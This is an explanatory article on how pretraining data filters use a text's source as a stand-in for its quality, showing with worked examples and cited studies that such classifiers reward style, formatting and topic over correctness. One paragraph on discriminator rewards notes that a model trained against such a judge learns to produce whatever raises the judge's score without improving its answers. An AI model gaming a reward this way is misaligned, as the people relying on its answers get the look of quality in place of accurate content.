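# Style and formatting confounds when a text's source stands in for its quality

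## What is a source label, and why is it used in place of a judgment of quality?

A source label records where a text came from, such as a website, a collection, a group of authors, or the model that generated it. Developers who train language models often use this label in place of a judgment of the text's quality. Suppose a developer wants to train a classifier (a program that learns to sort items from labelled examples) to recognise good physics explanations. The developer gathers pages on how a wing produces lift, half from an encyclopedia and half from a discussion forum, and marks every encyclopedia article "good" and every forum post "bad" without reading any of them. One of the articles repeats the old mistake that the air passing over a wing must rejoin the air passing beneath it at the same moment. One of the forum posts, misspelt and rather rude, points out that the upper stream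 arrives first. The classifier is then trained on the mistaken article as a "good" example and on the post that corrects it as a "bad" one.

Either of those two labels could be wrong, but source labels are still informative on average. Editors check encyclopedia articles and mostly nobody checks forum posts, so an article drawn at random is more likely to be right than a post drawn at random. Judging each document directly would also take too much time and money. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, released a pool of 200 billion web documents for experiments on training data. A person who read one every minute, without sleeping, would need about 380,000 years to finish. Physicists who could grade accounts of lift are scarce and have to be paid, whereas the web address comes free with the page. A source label also saves the developer from having to get graders to agree on what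 quality means. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a paper on cleaning web text line by line, cites earlier work in noting that there is no universal standard for "high-quality" data.

The shortcut works only if the source treated as better is in fact better on average, which is often true. The classifier must also tell the sources apart by the features that make one better, and the labels don't ensure that. Much of an encyclopedia's reliability comes from people challenging claims, checking them and rewriting sentences, but this work leaves few traces in the finished text. When the classifier scores an unknown web page, no editor has checked the page, and the page can resemble an encyclopedia article only in wording, layout and subject.

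### Filtering, tagging and rewarding

The most common use of source labels is to decide what a model trains on. In the simplest version, the label determines how often the model trains on a text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) sampled the collections they viewed as higher-quality more often than the rest. Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web crawl. A more ambitious version uses a classifier to extend the label to pages that never had it.

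Tagging keeps all the text in the training data, including the forum's correct account of lift. The developer puts a short source tag, such as the name of the site, at the start of each document, and the model learns to predict the text that follows each tag. When the developer later supplies the encyclopedia's tag, the model continues the way documents under that tag usually do. But this means the model reproduces whatever encyclopedia pages have in common, and their tone may be more uniform than their accuracy.

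Labels can also supply a reward, called a discriminator reward. The model writes an answer, a judge estimates the probability that it came from the better source, and training pushes the model towards answers with high estimates. Whereas a filter picks among pages whose authors mostly didn't know about it, this reward trains the model to produce any feature that raises the judge's estimate, whether or not it makes the answer better. That makes the reward vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimises it.

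### How a quality filter works

Classifier-based quality filtering extends a label from a few thousand documents to the whole web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes its standard form. The developer starts with a small trusted set, a very large body of ordinary web text, and k, the fraction of the web text to keep.

1. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in their experiments), so that similar documents get similar lists.
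2. The developer draws equal numbers of documents from the trusted set and from the web text, and fits a logistic regression, a formula that weighs those numbers and returns a score s(x) between 0 and 1 for any document x. The score estimates how likely x is to belong to the trusted set.
3. The classifier scores a sample of the web text. This gives C(s), the share of web documents that score s or lower.
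4. The filter keeps document x if C(s(x)) ≥ 1 − k. With k = 0.1, the top tenth stays.

The source label enters only at step 2. After that, practitioners call s(x) a "quality signal", although it still measures how much a text resembles one collection rather than another. The other collection is a random sample of the web, which includes good documents such as lecture notes. If a university's page on lift is drawn, it becomes a negative example.

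Because the classifier has to run over everything, developers use one that needs little compute. *MiniCPM4* (MiniCPM Team, 2025), a report on a family of small models, estimates that scoring 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 6,000 GPU hours with a classifier built on a neural language model. With fastText, a much simpler tool that works from words and short word sequences, it would take under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used an even simpler classifier, a logistic regression on hashed word counts. Word counts don't record word order, so a classifier of this type must give the same score to "The upper stream arrives before the lower" and "the lower stream arrives before the upper", even though one is true and the other false.

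Brown and colleagues also replaced the hard cut at step 4 with random selection, to keep mostly high-scoring documents and a few unlike the trusted set. They kept a document if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with shape parameter 9 was larger than 1 − s(x), which happens with probability (2 − s)⁻⁹. A document with a score of 1 always stays, one at 0.9 stays about 42% of the time, one at 0.5 under 3%, and one at 0 about once in 512. Filtering still reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a loss of about 98.7%, which *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) calls extremely aggressive.

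### Which texts developers have trusted

GPT-3's trusted set consisted of Wikipedia, a collection of web books, and WebText, which contains pages from links that internet users had upvoted. Brown and colleagues described WebText as a "proxy for high-quality documents". As evidence for the filter, they reported that it lowered the model's prediction error on a range of other text samples, but they gave no further detailed analysis.

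Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, Meta's report on its first models of that name, used pages that Wikipedia cites as the label, rather than Wikipedia's own articles. They trained a linear classifier to separate these references from random web pages, and discarded any page it did not classify as a reference. This label is arguably closer to a judgment of content, since an editor once decided that the cited page supported a claim. Cited pages also vary more in style than Wikipedia articles do, because they include newspaper reports, journal papers and company statements. But *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) explains that pages also had to pass an earlier filter, which used a model of short word sequences to score their similarity to Wikipedia's own text.

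Li and colleagues then built a trusted set from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-generated instructions and answers, and high-scoring posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. To compare it with older choices, they filtered the same web text with each trusted set, kept the top 10%, and trained a model of 7 billion parameters on that text. Their main measure was an average over 22 test tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect performance scores 100. The new set led to a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for an approximation of GPT-3's mixture and 35.7 for Wikipedia. Li and colleagues say they could not explore run-to-run variation sufficiently, so small gaps deserve little weight, but the 3.5-point lead over the closest older choice is not especially small.

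That result makes it hard to assume that encyclopedia text is good and forum text is bad, and two other experiments in the same paper support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues sorted websites into fifths by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other sites link to them, and no fifth made better training data than a random sample of the whole. They also tried replacing a third of the training data with material from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. This helped when the rest was loosely filtered web text, but lowered the score from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest was their own best-filtered text. It is less clear why the winning trusted set did better. Its documents are largely requests followed by direct answers, and many of the tests consist of questions, so the benchmark gain could reflect better content or a better match in form.

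### Scores from a language model

FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of a large web corpus, used no trusted set. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, prompted the language model Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Their prompt focused on grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages such as scientific abstracts. They then trained a small model to predict the scores, ran it over 15 trillion tokens, and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

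A score of this kind depends on the page's text, so an identical page on another site would get the same score. That makes it different from a source label, but it can still carry the same bias. If the annotating model rates encyclopedic prose above plain prose with the same content, the small model learns to do so too, and the usual check won't reveal it. Penedo and colleagues reported an F1 score of 82% for their classifier (F1 combines the share of selected pages that belong in the selection with the share of all such pages that the classifier finds), but they took Llama's scores as the truth, so the figure measures how well the small model copies the large one.

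Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, compared the language model annotator's scores with human ones. Three human raters scored each of 100 documents using the model's criteria, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower, a large gap on a scale where 3 is the pass mark. But the raters were master's students, and the researchers had picked documents whose classifier score changed most when a model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The result shows that the annotator scored these pages too high by the raters' standard, but not how much of the excess was due to style, because a model that scored every document too high would produce the same gap.

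Some developers no longer rely on either kind of label without testing it. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined Li and colleagues' filter with two classifiers trained on language-model scores, but warned that labels from such classifiers may not match how well a model trained on the text performs. They therefore sorted the web text into 20 groups by score, continued training a partly trained model on each group, and renamed the groups according to the test results. The MiniCPM Team objected that language-model scores bring in the model's biases and that choosing a trusted set by hand is subjective. They tested candidate sets in a similar way, adding each to the last stage of a small model's training, which took about 110 GPU hours per test, compared with 1,200 for training from scratch. In practice, both teams defined quality as whatever raises benchmark scores. This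 is a more direct check than looking at where a page came from, but it doesn't test whether the page is correct.

### Content quality, topic, register and surface markers

"Quality" in this literature covers several properties that can vary separately. Content quality is whether what a text says is correct, informative and well reasoned, whatever its wording or layout. In the pages about wings, changing "the upper stream arrives first" to "both streams arrive together" alters only a short phrase but makes the content wrong. Topic is what the text is about. The developer in the example held topic fixed by collecting pages on a single question. But a real crawl contains used-car listings, which have no counterpart in an encyclopedia, so a classifier can separate much of the trusted set from the web by subject alone.

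Register is the variety of language suited to a setting. "The flow over the upper surface reaches the trailing edge earlier" is encyclopedic prose and "nah, the top air gets there first" is forum chat, but both make the same claim. A surface marker is any feature of a text that can change without changing what the text claims, such as its length, headings, citation format or formal tone. The heading "References" is a surface marker, but the sources listed under it are relevant to the content if they support the text.

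A surface marker becomes a style confound when it correlates with the source label, so that a model can predict the label without assessing content. Suppose every encyclopedia article about wings ends with a "References" heading and no forum post does. A classifier could then sort the developer's collection perfectly by checking for that one word. It would also sort new pages from the same two sites perfectly, as long as the pattern held. But if a forum user repeated the mistake about rejoining air and pasted the heading below it, the post would get a top score.

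## When does a classifier trained on source labels learn style instead of correctness?

A source classifier's task is to tell two sources apart, and style often separates them better than truth does. Even a perfect source classifier would therefore give high scores for style, as does a crude one that only checks for a "References" heading.

### The ideal classifier ranks texts by likelihood ratio

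Suppose a developer draws equal numbers of texts from an expert source and from some other source. An ideal classifier, the best that unlimited data and computing could produce, gives a text x the score

s(x) = P(x | expert) / [P(x | expert) + P(x | other)].

Here P(x | expert) is the probability of the text under the expert source. Dividing the numerator and denominator by P(x | other) gives s = r / (1 + r), where r = P(x | expert) / P(x | other) is the likelihood ratio. Since s increases with r, the classifier ranks texts by their likelihood ratios, as Nait Saada and colleagues point out.

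A high-scoring text can therefore be atypical of the expert source. A type of page that makes up 0.1% of the expert source and 0.001% of the other has a ratio of 100. A type that makes up 5% of the expert source and 1% of the other has a ratio of 5, so it ranks lower even though it is fifty times as common among the expert texts.

The formula also has no term for truth, so correct statements, like semicolons, raise the score only to the extent that they are more common in the expert source.

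### How a formal falsehood can outrank an informal truth

In an invented example, 95% of the expert source's texts are correct and 90% are formal. In the other source, 70% are correct and 10% are formal. If style and correctness are independent within each source, multiplying their rates gives the share of each kind of text. Formal falsehoods, for instance, make up 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5% of the expert source and 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% of the other, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5.

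| Kind of text | Share of expert source | Share of other source | Likelihood ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal and correct | 85.5% | 7% | 12.2 | 0.92 |
| Formal and false | 4.5% | 3% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Informal and correct | 9.5% | 63% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Informal and false | 0.5% | 27% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The formal falsehood has a likelihood ratio about ten times that of the informal truth. The classifier is predicting the source correctly, since 60% of the formal falsehoods in the balanced sample come from the expert source. The developer makes the error by reading 0.60 and 0.13 as measures of quality.

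Correctness still has some effect, because a correct formal text ranks above a false one. How much this helps depends on what share of the texts the developer keeps. Suppose the developer uses the classifier to filter the other source, where exactly a tenth of the texts are formal. Keeping the top 10% selects all the formal texts, of which 70% are correct, no better than a random sample. Keeping the top 7% would select only correct texts, and keeping the top 73% would give a selection that is 96% correct. Both of these results require a classifier that can distinguish correct texts from false ones. If the classifier responds only to style, about 70% of the selection is correct whatever share the developer keeps.

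### The odds-ratio condition

The same reversal happens under a simple general condition. Let f be the share of formal texts in the expert source and c the share of correct ones, and let f′ and c′ be the corresponding shares in the other source. If style and correctness are independent within each source, a formal falsehood outranks an informal truth when

f(1 − c) / [f′(1 − c′)] > (1 − f)c / [(1 − f′)c′].

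Moving everything about style to the left and everything about correctness to the right gives

[f / (1 − f)] ÷ [f′ / (1 − f′)] > [c / (1 − c)] ÷ [c′ / (1 − c′)].

Each side is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a feature in the expert source divided by its odds in the other source. The odds are the share of texts that have the feature divided by the share that don't. For formality, the odds are 9 in the expert source and 1/9 in the other, so the odds ratio is 81. For correctness, the odds are 19 and about 2.33, so the odds ratio is about 8.1. Dividing 81 by 8.1 gives the tenfold gap between the formal falsehood and the informal truth.

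The reversal would occur even with a smaller style gap. If 75% of the expert texts and 25% of the others were formal, the odds ratio would be 9, which is still enough. With the original gap, the expert source would have to be correct about 99.5% of the time to prevent the reversal.

Several weak markers together can also outweigh correctness. Suppose 60% of expert texts and a third of the others have section headings, an odds ratio of 3. If a second marker has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group, the two have a combined odds ratio of 9. A falsehood with both markers then outranks a truth with neither if the odds ratio for correctness is below 9. In practice markers tend to occur together, so their odds ratios don't multiply this way, but a register has many markers. A developer can count them easily, but estimating the odds ratio for correctness requires checking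 texts, which source labels were meant to avoid.

### What changes when style and correctness are linked

Without independence, the overall rates of formality and correctness are not enough to predict the reversal. The developer would have to know the ratio of formal falsehoods to informal truths in each source. The reversal happens when this ratio is higher in the expert source, as in the example, where it is 0.47 in the expert source and 0.05 in the other.

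Suppose the expert source's editors check its formal articles closely but barely check its informal notes, so that most of its errors are in the notes. This counteracts the reversal, but if the overall rates stay the same, the informal truth scores higher only when more than 95% of the expert source's errors are in the notes.

Suppose style and correctness are linked within the other source, so that 90% of its formal texts are correct, with the overall rates unchanged. Formal falsehoods then make up only 1% of that source. Because they are rarer there, their likelihood ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.5, and they score higher. Yet a filter that keeps the top tenth now does better, since 90% of the formal texts it keeps are correct instead of 70%. So a reversal between two kinds of text doesn't prove that the filter does harm. The filter's effect also depends on whether style goes with correctness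 in the texts that the developer is filtering.

In one special case, source labels rank texts exactly as true quality labels would. Suppose both sources mix the same population of good texts with the same population of bad texts, and the expert source merely has more of the good ones. If q is how much more probable a text is among the good texts than among the bad, and the good texts make up a share π of the expert source and π′ of the other, then

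r = (πq + 1 − π) / (π′q + 1 − π′).

This rises with q whenever π is larger than π′, so the two rankings agree. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) recounts a matching result for training, that maximising AUROC on the mixed sets has the same solution as maximising it on clean labels. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the result to a broad range of cases where the chance of a wrong label varies by item.

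The invented example falls outside this special case because its correct texts are mostly formal in one source and mostly informal in the other. An encyclopedia and a forum would fit it only if good forum posts read like good encyclopedia articles.

### Why real classifiers do worse than the ideal one

The ideal classifier at least takes correctness into account, but a real one may not, because of what researchers call shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the examples of image classifiers that detected grass instead of cows, or a metal token instead of pneumonia. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks during training, but carries none once the classifier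 is in use. Formality in the invented example behaves much the same way. It greatly helps predict the source, but within the other source it gives no information about whether a text is correct.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates two properties that make a model rely on a feature. One is predictivity, which *Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines as the fraction of examples in which the feature matches the label. In the invented example, formality has a predictivity of 90% and correctness only 62.5%. Adding correctness to formality doesn't improve accuracy, because the best guess for a formal text is "expert" whether or not the text is correct. It lowers the average log loss, which logistic regression minimises, only from about 0.33 to 0.30. Even a classifier that could check every fact would therefore gain little by doing so.

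The other property is availability, or how easily a model can extract the feature. *Sometimes less is more* notes that availability is hard to quantify outside toy datasets, so nobody can measure how much more available formality is than truth, but the difference is probably large. Formal wording is visible in every sentence of a text, while a mistake may occupy three words. To reject the claim that both airstreams arrive together, a classifier needs some physics or an outside source, and a small model trained to sort documents with minimal compute has little of either. Many classifiers also read only the first few hundred words, which is enough to detect the register but misses any later error.

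Training then adds to the imbalance. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes an experiment in which pairs of image features predicted the label equally well. Models tended to represent one feature more strongly, usually the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises other work in which models used easy features even when harder ones predicted better, and in which deeper networks were more biased towards easy features. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut also became easier to learn as its correlation with the true label grew. Much of this evidence comes from images and synthetic data, so it supports the case for text only by analogy. Studies of news articles test that case more directly.

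### News articles labelled by publisher

Several datasets for detecting unreliable news rely on source labels. The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates each news outlet as a whole, and dataset builders give every article its outlet's label. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) describes one mislabeled article, a *Daily Mail* report that a politician was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was reliable and similar to what highly rated sites such as the BBC published that day, but it was labeled "unreliable" because it appeared in the *Daily Mail*.

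Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on titles and articles from a large collection of this kind, cutting the text at 512 tokens. Half the articles were labelled "reliable" and half "unreliable". When the researchers split the articles at random between training and testing, RoBERTa labelled 96.9% of the test articles correctly. On sites it had not seen in training, its accuracy fell to an average of 80.4% over five runs, with the best run above 90% and the worst below 60%.

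They then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that "unreliable" became an arbitrary tag. RoBERTa still scored 95.0% with the shuffled labels, which it could do only by recognising which site an article came from. Its 96.9% with the real labels is therefore little evidence that it had learned anything about reliability.

The 80.4% on unseen sites is harder to interpret. It is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so something the model learned did carry over, but it might be a sign of reliability or just a style that unreliable sites share. Zhou and colleagues found that the model did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label, but they measured resemblance with the model's own internal representation of the articles, which probably builds in some of that relationship. They also scored answers against the site's label, so a "correct" answer means the model matched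 the publisher's rating, whatever the article said.

Individual words are sometimes enough to predict a source label. On a dataset of Reddit posts labeled by source, Zhou and colleagues' word-count classifier scored 86.9%. Other researchers had reported 86.4% for BERT, a much more capable language model. One of the word-count classifier's most heavily weighted words was "psbattle", a tag from a Reddit picture-editing forum.

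Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, later found a similar problem in a widely used "fake news" collection. Its 21,417 real articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier trained on the subject tag alone achieved a perfect F1 score because the real and fake articles share no tags. After Verma removed the tags, the agency's name and all duplicate articles, a linear classifier that counted words and word pairs still scored 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 single words with the highest weights lowered the score only to 0.926. A developer therefore couldn't solve the problem by removing a few telltale words, because the difference in house style runs through the whole text.

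Verma also tested the trained models on a separate set of short claims that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated individually. The models' AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. The change from full articles to short claims could explain part of the drop, but the result is consistent with the models having learned to recognise the publishers while learning very little about truth.

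A more capable model's performance fell further on unfamiliar topics. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored 0.9993 within the collection, higher than the linear classifier. When Verma tested both on new topics, DistilBERT lost 12.9 points of average precision, a measure of how well a model ranks items, while the linear classifier lost 5.2. DistilBERT is tiny by current standards, so the comparison doesn't show that the largest models would fail in the same way. The result is more relevant to web filtering, where classifiers are kept small because they have to score trillions of tokens.

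### Telling datasets and models apart

News publishers differ in reliability, so a classifier that separates them might be picking up some of that difference. Reliability is a much less plausible explanation when a classifier separates collections built from the same web crawl. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, compared three such collections, C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and their developers used similar steps to remove junk and duplicates. A model with 160 million parameters assigned passages to the right collection 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

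The model was 88% accurate at telling C4 from FineWeb. Two machine-learning researchers who had studied samples from both averaged 63% on 100 passages. Two people are a small sample, but the gap suggests that a developer can't rule out a style confound by reading some samples and seeing no difference. Sources that developers use as labels are even easier to separate. The same kind of model chose the right source 98.25% of the time when the options were Wikipedia, scientific papers, code, Stack Exchange and two sets of web pages.

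Formatting accounts for a large part of a classifier's ability to identify a text's source. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and irregular spacing from C4 and FineWeb, source-classification accuracy fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. It was still 66.0% after a language model rewrote the passages with little formatting, and word counts alone gave 63.5%. No single marker explains the result, and some of the remaining accuracy may come from differences in topic.

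These traces also appear in the output of models trained on the text. Mansour and Heckel generated text from three language models, each trained on a different web collection. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the right collection for 89.2% of the generated passages, compared with 89.8% for the original text. A model trained on filtered pages is therefore likely to reproduce the surface markers that the filter selected.

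The same test works when source labels name the model that wrote a text. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a classifier to identify which of m models produced a passage. Accuracy above 1/m means that the models leave recognisable traces. Mansour and Heckel's classifier could distinguish answers by Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 97.4% accuracy. After they trained the small model on 30,000 of GPT-4o's answers, accuracy fell to 79.8%. The drop shows that the small model's answers had become more like GPT-4o's, which could be because their content improved or because the model copied GPT-4o's phrasing.

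### Perfect ranking from the source alone

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, studied classifiers meant to separate machine-written from human-written Russian, using 1,079 documents from four language models and 803 from human archives. One classifier received only an identifier for the platform each document came from, and none of the text. Kirichenko tested it on 18 held-out groups of documents, 13 of which contained both human and machine texts. Its median AUROC over those 13 was 1.0, so in the typical group it ranked every machine text above every human one.

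But at the usual threshold of 0.5, its median false positive rate was also 1.0, so in the median case it labelled every human document from an unfamiliar platform as machine-written. The two results are compatible. If the classifier gives documents from any unfamiliar platform a default score of 0.7, say, and machine documents 0.99, it ranks them perfectly but mislabels every human document. A quality filter that keeps a fixed fraction of the web avoids the threshold problem because it uses only the order of the scores. But a perfect order isn't reassuring if the platform's name alone can produce it.

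The classifiers that did read the documents could use many surface markers. Four formatting features alone gave a median AUROC of 0.98, but length alone gave 0.44, so it was not a useful clue in this collection. Kirichenko picked out one document for its unstable scores and removed its emphasis markers. After preprocessing, the full text was identical to the character, but the software now treated the bold lines as ordinary prose instead of headings. The estimated probability that a machine had written the document fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six classifiers that Kirichenko applied to it.

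## What do the quality filters in use select?

Researchers can check a quality filter by comparing its scores with independent judgments, such as essay grades or ratings of a news outlet's accuracy. Gururangan, Card and colleagues did this for GPT-3's filter in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's published description by training a logistic regression to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a replica of WebText from random web pages. Their version was 91.7% accurate on held-out text. Developers have since moved to other sets of trusted text, but many still use the same kind of classifier.

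### GPT-3's filter against independent judgments

Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means that at any cut-off, the filter would have kept shares of the two groups that differed by no more than about two percentage points. A likely reason is that both kinds of outlet write in a news style, and mainstream news sites are the most common sources in the WebText replica. The ratings describe outlets rather than articles, so some of the 7,700 articles from low-rated outlets were surely accurate.

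The researchers ran the filter on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12 between its scores and the examiners' grades. Among essays answering the same question, those with high grades scored less than 8 percentage points above those with low grades. Topic had a much larger effect. At the same grade, essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored about 69 points above essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. The travel question tends to draw out personal experiences, which are rarer in encyclopedias and newspapers.

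"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" uses 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools to study register and authorship. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, it estimates the effect of each feature with the others held constant. A piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling a piece's length added 9 points, and using words such as "I" or "you" subtracted 5. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas also scored higher. Each of these school-level effects was modest (doubling local home values was associated with a 1-point increase), and together they explained 14% of the variation between schools. Better-funded schools may also produce better journalism, so the demographic result doesn't separate style from content. The effects of pronouns and essay questions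 are harder to explain as differences in content quality.

### Higher benchmark scores without a closer match

Filtering can still be useful. In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues compared seven kinds of model-based filter, and a fastText classifier led to the best benchmark scores. Nait Saada and colleagues investigated where such gains come from. They trained 350-million-parameter models on selections from RedPajama-V2, a 32-trillion-token web collection, varying the trusted set and k, the fraction of web text that the filter keeps. They always kept enough text to train without repetition, so a shortage of data could not affect the results.

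Their main test was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as they tightened the filter with four of their five trusted sets, including OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with machine-written answers, and KnowledgePile, a collection of web pages with specialist knowledge. With the fifth, a set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the smallest values of k, probably because the selected text had become too specialised.

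If the filter worked by finding text like the trusted set, the models should also have become better at predicting the trusted set. The researchers measured this with the loss, the average error in predicting each next token. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell at first and then rose as the filter tightened. With OpenOrca or KnowledgePile as the trusted set, the strictest filters produced models that predicted it worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

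For a model that had learned its training text perfectly, the loss would be

H(trusted) + KL(trusted ‖ filtered).

The first term measures how unpredictable the trusted set is, and the filter doesn't change it. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution of the filtered text differs from that of the trusted set. A rising loss therefore suggests that stricter filtering moves the selection away from the trusted set. This is an approximation, because small models don't learn their training text perfectly, but it explains how the benchmark scores and the loss could rise together.

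The filter moves away because it ranks by likelihood ratio. Take the two types of page from the earlier example, a rare one with a ratio of 100 and a common one with a ratio of 5. A cut-off at 10 removes the second type completely, although it is fifty times as common as the first among the expert texts. A cut-off at 4 keeps both, but in the proportions of the ordinary web, where the second type is a thousand times as common. In general, if r(x) is the ratio and τ the cut-off,

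p_filtered(x) ∝ p_trusted(x) / r(x) when r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

Nait Saada and colleagues call this implicit filtering of the trusted set, because the selected data resembles only those trusted documents that look unlike the ordinary web. To check, they split KnowledgePile into tenths by classifier score. As the filter tightened, the models' loss on the top tenth kept falling while their loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply, and the average over all ten groups gave the U-shape. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top tenth also helped with ARC-Easy, but fine-tuning on the whole of KnowledgePile didn't. The researchers argue that trusted documents resembling the web are probably worse, since the web is full of noise. But the top tenth may also resemble the test questions more closely in form or subject, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

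They then asked whether a developer with unlimited trusted text should train on it directly. They used OpenOrca to select the best-scoring 20% of the web text and treated this large selection as a new trusted set. A model trained directly on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They next trained a second classifier using this trusted set and kept the top 1% of the web text. A model trained on that 1% reached 53.8%. So filtering towards a trusted set can beat training on the set itself. But the trusted set here was filtered web text that nobody had vetted, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages would beat an equally large collection that experts had checked.

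A comparison with importance sampling also supports this. Importance sampling picks web text to match the trusted set's proportions, instead of favouring whatever is rare on the web. With OpenOrca as the trusted set, models trained on its selections predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selections, but had lower benchmark accuracy. With ARC-Easy as the trusted set, importance sampling gave better accuracy on ARC-Easy.

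### Does the score measure quality?

The researchers also proposed a formal property that a quality ranking should have, which they call data-conditioning. Dataset A is better conditioned than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B itself:

L(θ_A, B) ≤ L(θ_B, B).

Here θ_A is the model after training on a fixed number of samples from A, and L(θ_A, B) is its average loss on B. With perfect training, no other dataset could prepare a model to predict B better than B itself. Real training is imperfect, and a model may learn the general patterns of language faster from clean text than from noisy text.

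The researchers first tried the test on a kind of quality they could control, by shuffling the tokens in some documents and varying the share of shuffled documents in each dataset. Models trained on less shuffled datasets mostly did better on the more heavily shuffled ones than models trained on those datasets, except for models trained on completely unshuffled text. The pattern disappeared when they repeated the test on web text ranked by a filter with OpenOrca as its trusted set. When they divided the web text into separate bands by score, models trained on average-scoring text predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands.

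Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the filter's score measures similarity in style or domain more than general quality. The failed test fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a score that measured correctness perfectly could fail the test too. Shuffling adds noise to a text, whereas an error about how wings work leaves the sentence easy to read. Accurate physics pages might not help a model predict used-car listings, or forum posts that repeat the mistake about the rejoining airstreams.

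Their evidence about length is more direct. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier learned to give short pages high scores. A first correction for length did not remove this bias, but a further adjustment did. A classifier trained on KnowledgePile did not have this bias, and GPT-3's filter had the opposite one, since it gave longer opinion pieces higher scores. Greater length can therefore raise or lower a page's quality score, depending on which collection the developer trusted.

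A filter can still improve training if most of what it discards is junk. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters to remove junk rather than for "carving out a tiny 'golden' subset". But when Su and colleagues continued a model's training on each of their 20 score groups, the top group did much better than every other, while the seven groups just below it barely differed. If removing junk were the whole benefit, the top group should not have stood out so clearly from groups that were already fairly clean. The top group may have contained better explanations, or more text in the same format as the tests.

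Filtering out junk is also different from filtering out harmful text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), quality filtering made a model worse at identifying toxic language and, to the researchers' surprise, more likely to produce it.

### Different filters select different pages

Su and colleagues compared two of the filters from the first section, the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the one from *DataComp-LM*, on a single snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one filter rated as high-quality, both agreed on only 10.1%. If the filters measured one underlying quality, they should agree more often.

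The two classifiers also favored different websites. Su and colleagues listed the 1,000 sites that supplied the most high-scoring documents under each classifier, and only 368 sites appeared on both lists. Britannica and the US National Institutes of Health ranked near the top for FineWeb-Edu. The other list had Stack Exchange second and LiveJournal third, with a fan-fiction site further down. The lists differ because the developers defined quality differently. One classifier was trained to predict a language model's judgments of educational value, and the other to recognize text that resembles answers and explanations.

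The other classifier also chose about 22% of the text that FineWeb-Edu chose. It selects roughly 11% of web text overall, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. Su and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on text from each selection and found the two about equally useful, with average scores over ten tests of 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu and 58.4 for the other. If two selections with so little in common do equally well, neither filter can have found most of the useful text on the web. When Su and colleagues accepted any page that at least one of three classifiers rated highly, they could label 25% of the text as high-quality, and a model trained on this larger selection averaged 59.4.

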